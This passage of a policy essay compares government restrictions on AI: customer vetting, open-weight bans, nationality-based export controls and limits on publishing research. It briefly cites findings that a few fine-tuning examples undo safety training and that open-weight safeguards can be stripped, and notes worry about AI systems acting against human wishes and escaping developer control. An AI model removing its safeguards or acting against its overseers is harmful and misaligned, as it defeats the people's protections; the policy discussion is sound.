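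Letting the government choose the customers is not enough by itself. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI agreed in June to offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. The rules for approval were no more public than a company's own would have been. OpenAI said it did not want the arrangement to become "the long-term default".

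Controls on customers also don't cover the developer's own use of a model. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. For example, even perfect vetting of OpenAI's customers would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

### A ban on open weights

The best argument for a ban on publishing weights is that publication is irreversible. Safeguards are also easy to remove. Gomes cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, undid a model's safety training. The same attack worked on a closed model whose owner let customers train it further, so keeping weights private is not enough by itself. But the owner of a closed model can stop offering further training.

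A ban does much worse on the other criteria. One country can't stop another country's companies from publishing open models, and recent ones have been only about four to seven months behind closed models. A ban would also take open models away from people who need them to protect themselves. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) opposes an outright American ban on foreign models because companies can run them cheaply on their own machines and have found them useful for security. Gomes adds that only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the specialised chips that AI needs. In other countries, a ban could leave people dependent on foreign services or push them towards unsupervised copies.

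Closed-model companies would gain customers from a ban. Uren repeats an Axios report that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every few months. The report is weak evidence because it relies on a single anonymous source close to the administration, and a ban could be right even if the report is true.

A ban would work much better if China joined it, since Chinese companies made all the most important open releases of 2026. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export limits on new open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes American legislation that would instead promote the country's own open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

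Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* proposes judging each model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already get. Developers would release most models freely and keep the riskiest for vetted researchers. This fits the criteria far better than a general ban, and governments have shown they can test models quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American testers assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and published their results four days before the developer's deadline for releasing the weights. The model did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20.

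By that test, there was little reason to stop the release. If the results had been alarming, though, neither government could have done much except warn people to prepare.

### Export control by nationality

The June 2026 directive is the clearest recent case of a restriction by nationality. It had an excellent chokepoint, because one letter to one company was enough, and it named specific models. But it sorted people by citizenship, which is a poor guide to whether they are criminals.

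The government published no criteria for its decision and initially made no exception for allies. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the decision (Winnipeg Free Press, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). Stamos had read an analysis by Amazon and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider, so an independent analysis would have been more persuasive.

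Two weeks after the directive, a second letter exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. The change was sensible and suggests that officials had come to see nationality as too crude a test.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe and China built their own systems and Russia revived an old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. National pride and military plans also played a part, but even close allies did not want to depend on American goodwill. The eight criteria do not include the possibility that a restriction will shorten its own head start by giving other countries a reason to build a substitute.

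The government did have one good excuse, since it already had legal power over exports but no law clearly allowed it to block a dangerous model at home. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator with the power to do so. One would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Such a law could apply the same test to American and foreign users. Export controls would still make sense against a particular danger, such as a hostile army's hacking unit, but a list of named organisations would target it more precisely than a rule against all foreigners.

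### Limits on publishing research

AI research is the hardest of the four to restrict well. A better training method can improve a medical model and a hacking model equally, so a rule broad enough to cover the dangerous uses would restrict general understanding. The rule would also come too late to contain some ideas, because they can spread before publication. The Fink committee noted that biologists often share results in conversations and at conferences before they submit a paper, and AI researchers can take ideas with them when they change employers.

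Mark and Scher nevertheless think classifying AI research would be a sound policy if courts would uphold it. They expect academic research to have constitutional protection, and commercial research to have somewhat less. The government could meet the strict test for prior restraints more easily for one working recipe than for a whole field.

A short delay for a specific result is easier to defend. Researchers already do this when they tell a software company about a flaw before publishing it. Some flaws, however, cannot be repaired. Uren mentions research from May 2026 on how to remove the safeguards from open-weight models quickly. This research could help criminals, and there is no patch for weights that people have already downloaded. But governments deciding whether to rely on those safeguards need to know how easily they fail. The researchers could have published the finding and kept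 the tools private, though a skilled reader might then have rebuilt the tools.

Classification would also keep research from people who could check the developers' claims about safety. Cleared reviewers could do some of that work, as the National Research Council's experts did for encryption, but there would be few of them, and they would depend on officials and companies for evidence.

### Objections to the criteria

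Five cases are too few to establish general rules. Hatz reports similar doubts among researchers who study the nuclear precedent, including Toby Ord's point that there are no direct counterfactuals in history. The cases are also not independent. American officials treated encryption as a weapon partly because they already had rules for weapons, and Dutch officials later applied export law to a paper on bird flu.

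The cases are also famous, unlike the wartime patent orders, so criteria drawn from them probably overemphasize leaks and abuses. Criteria drawn from a random sample of forgotten restrictions might put more weight on whether officials acted quickly and less on whether anyone could appeal.

A more serious problem is that AI may bring a danger unlike any in the past. The five older restrictions were all meant to control what people might do with knowledge or tools. Mark and Scher also worry about AI systems that act against human wishes, and they doubt that society could recover from a mistake with a system more intelligent than people. Keeping such a system from the public would not help much if the developer could not control its own copy. The rules would have to limit what developers build and how they test it, which the eight criteria barely cover.

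The criteria also conflict. Wider access helps defenders protect themselves but creates more opportunities for a leak, and an appeal takes time that may not be available in an emergency. There is no agreed way to weigh the criteria, and nothing in the historical record shows which weighting is right, but the choice affects how the cases rank. If each "Yes" in the historical table counts as 1, each "No" as 0, and everything else as a half, the virology policy scores 4.5 out of 8, nuclear secrecy 3.5, the encryption controls 2.5, the Licensing Act 2 and the Bible rule 0.5. If an end date counted three times as much as the other criteria, the Licensing Act would rise to 4 and rank above nuclear secrecy.

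The criteria are more useful for finding faults that are easy to correct. For example, the Commerce Department could have published its standards in June without helping hackers, and Anthropic could set a date for reviewing its pause without promising to end the pause then.

### Which criterion should dominate?

Many advocates of openness care most about the people whom restrictions shut out. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI with the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a dissident planning a protest. If she uses a company's hosted model, the company can read her questions and a government can demand them. Many people under authoritarian rule also lack a bank card that the companies accept. She avoids both problems by running an open model on her own computer. Gladstein's other main concern is monopoly,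 and he thinks open weights move power from corporations to the public.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers in December to preserve access to open models, citing lower costs among the benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Advocates of restriction would make severe and irreversible harm the first criterion. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that governments should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, while avoiding "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Mark and Scher go further and want developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Like Judge Warren in the *Progressive* case, they fear an irreversible mistake.

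Gladstein's dissident needs a private and fairly capable assistant, not the best hacking model. A rule that delayed only models with new and dangerous abilities would leave her with the open models she already has. It would also cover most of what Anthropic says it fears. The two sides would still disagree about who should decide that a model is too dangerous and how much evidence that decision should require.
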